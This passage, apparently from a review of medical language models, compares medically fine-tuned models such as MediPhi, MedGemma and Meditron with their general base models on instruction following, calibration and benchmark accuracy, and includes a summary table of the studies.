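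Medical training also made MediPhi worse at following the prompt's instruction to put its reasoning between special markers. Phi-3.5-Instruct did so 62% of the time and MediPhi 39%. Both gave their answers in a valid format about 98% of the time, so an accuracy score would not have shown this decline.

Tanwar and colleagues found that tuning changed only a small part of each model. In the two Aloe models, most of the new patterns appeared in the feed-forward blocks, while the changes to attention mainly strengthened existing patterns. The best-known account of factual recall places stored facts in feed-forward blocks, so the new patterns could reflect new medical knowledge. But versions of Qwen tuned for mathematics and programming changed in the same places, so the location doesn't show that the Aloe models had learned medical facts.

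Instruction tuning can affect calibration too. GPT-4 and Moon's small models became less well calibrated after later training that had nothing to do with medicine, so a medical model's overconfidence could come from instruction tuning rather than the medical text. Li and colleagues' two medical models differed in calibration, which doesn't suggest a consistent effect of medical text. Measuring one model's calibration before and after each stage of training would separate the causes.

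### The comparisons side by side

The last three rows of the table compare models that differ in more than medical training. In the other rows, the medical model and the model it is compared with have the same or nearly the same starting point.

| Study | Medical model and general rival | Weights (billions) | Test | Text supplied | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Seven models and their bases | 7–70 | Exam and research questions | Mostly none | Base more often, but half were ties |
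| Jeong and colleagues | Ten models and their bases | 7–70 | Clinical notes | The note | Base more often |
| Xiong and colleagues | Meditron and Llama 2 | 70 | Exam and research questions | None, then retrieved passages | Medical, by 6.8 points both times |
| Buskila | MedGemma and Gemma 3 | 4 | MedQA | None | Medical, by 6.8 points |
| Buskila | MedGemma and Gemma 3 | 4 | MedQA | Retrieved passages | Medical, by 4.1 points |
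| Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues | MedGemma and Gemma 3 | 27 | Open questions on HIV | None | Medical, on all four scores |
| Tanwar and colleagues | MediPhi and Phi-3.5-Instruct | 3.5 | Ten medical tests | Mostly none | Almost level |
| Fan and colleagues | Case-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7 | Hospital records | The record | Medical, on all five tasks |
| Fan and colleagues | Textbook-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7 | Hospital records | The record | Split |
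| Onyame and colleagues | Retrained Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Instruct | 1.5–32 | Questions in 13 languages | None | Medical, by 20 to 32 points |
| Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues | Med42-v2 and Llama 3.3 | 70 | Open questions on HIV | None | General |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Three medical models and Llama 3.1 | 7–8 | Exam and research questions | Varied | General |
| Kim and colleagues | Four medical and seven general models | Varied | Hallucination tests | Varied | General, by 25 points |

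General models did better in all three unmatched comparisons, in which they were newer, larger or both. When medical models were compared with the base models they were built from, they did best if their training resembled the test. Those tuned mainly on papers usually did worse than their bases on clinical notes, while the one trained on hospital records did better than its base on records from the same database. Which model does better with supplied text therefore also depends on whether it was trained on that kind of text.

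MedGemma outperformed Gemma at two sizes, which is the best evidence that medical training can help a recent model. Google made both models, so it may have been able to limit forgetting by mixing Gemma's original training material with the medical text, though this is conjecture. Most of the matched comparisons measured accuracy on questions with fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about how often a medical model gives a made-up contraindication in a longer answer, or answers "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.
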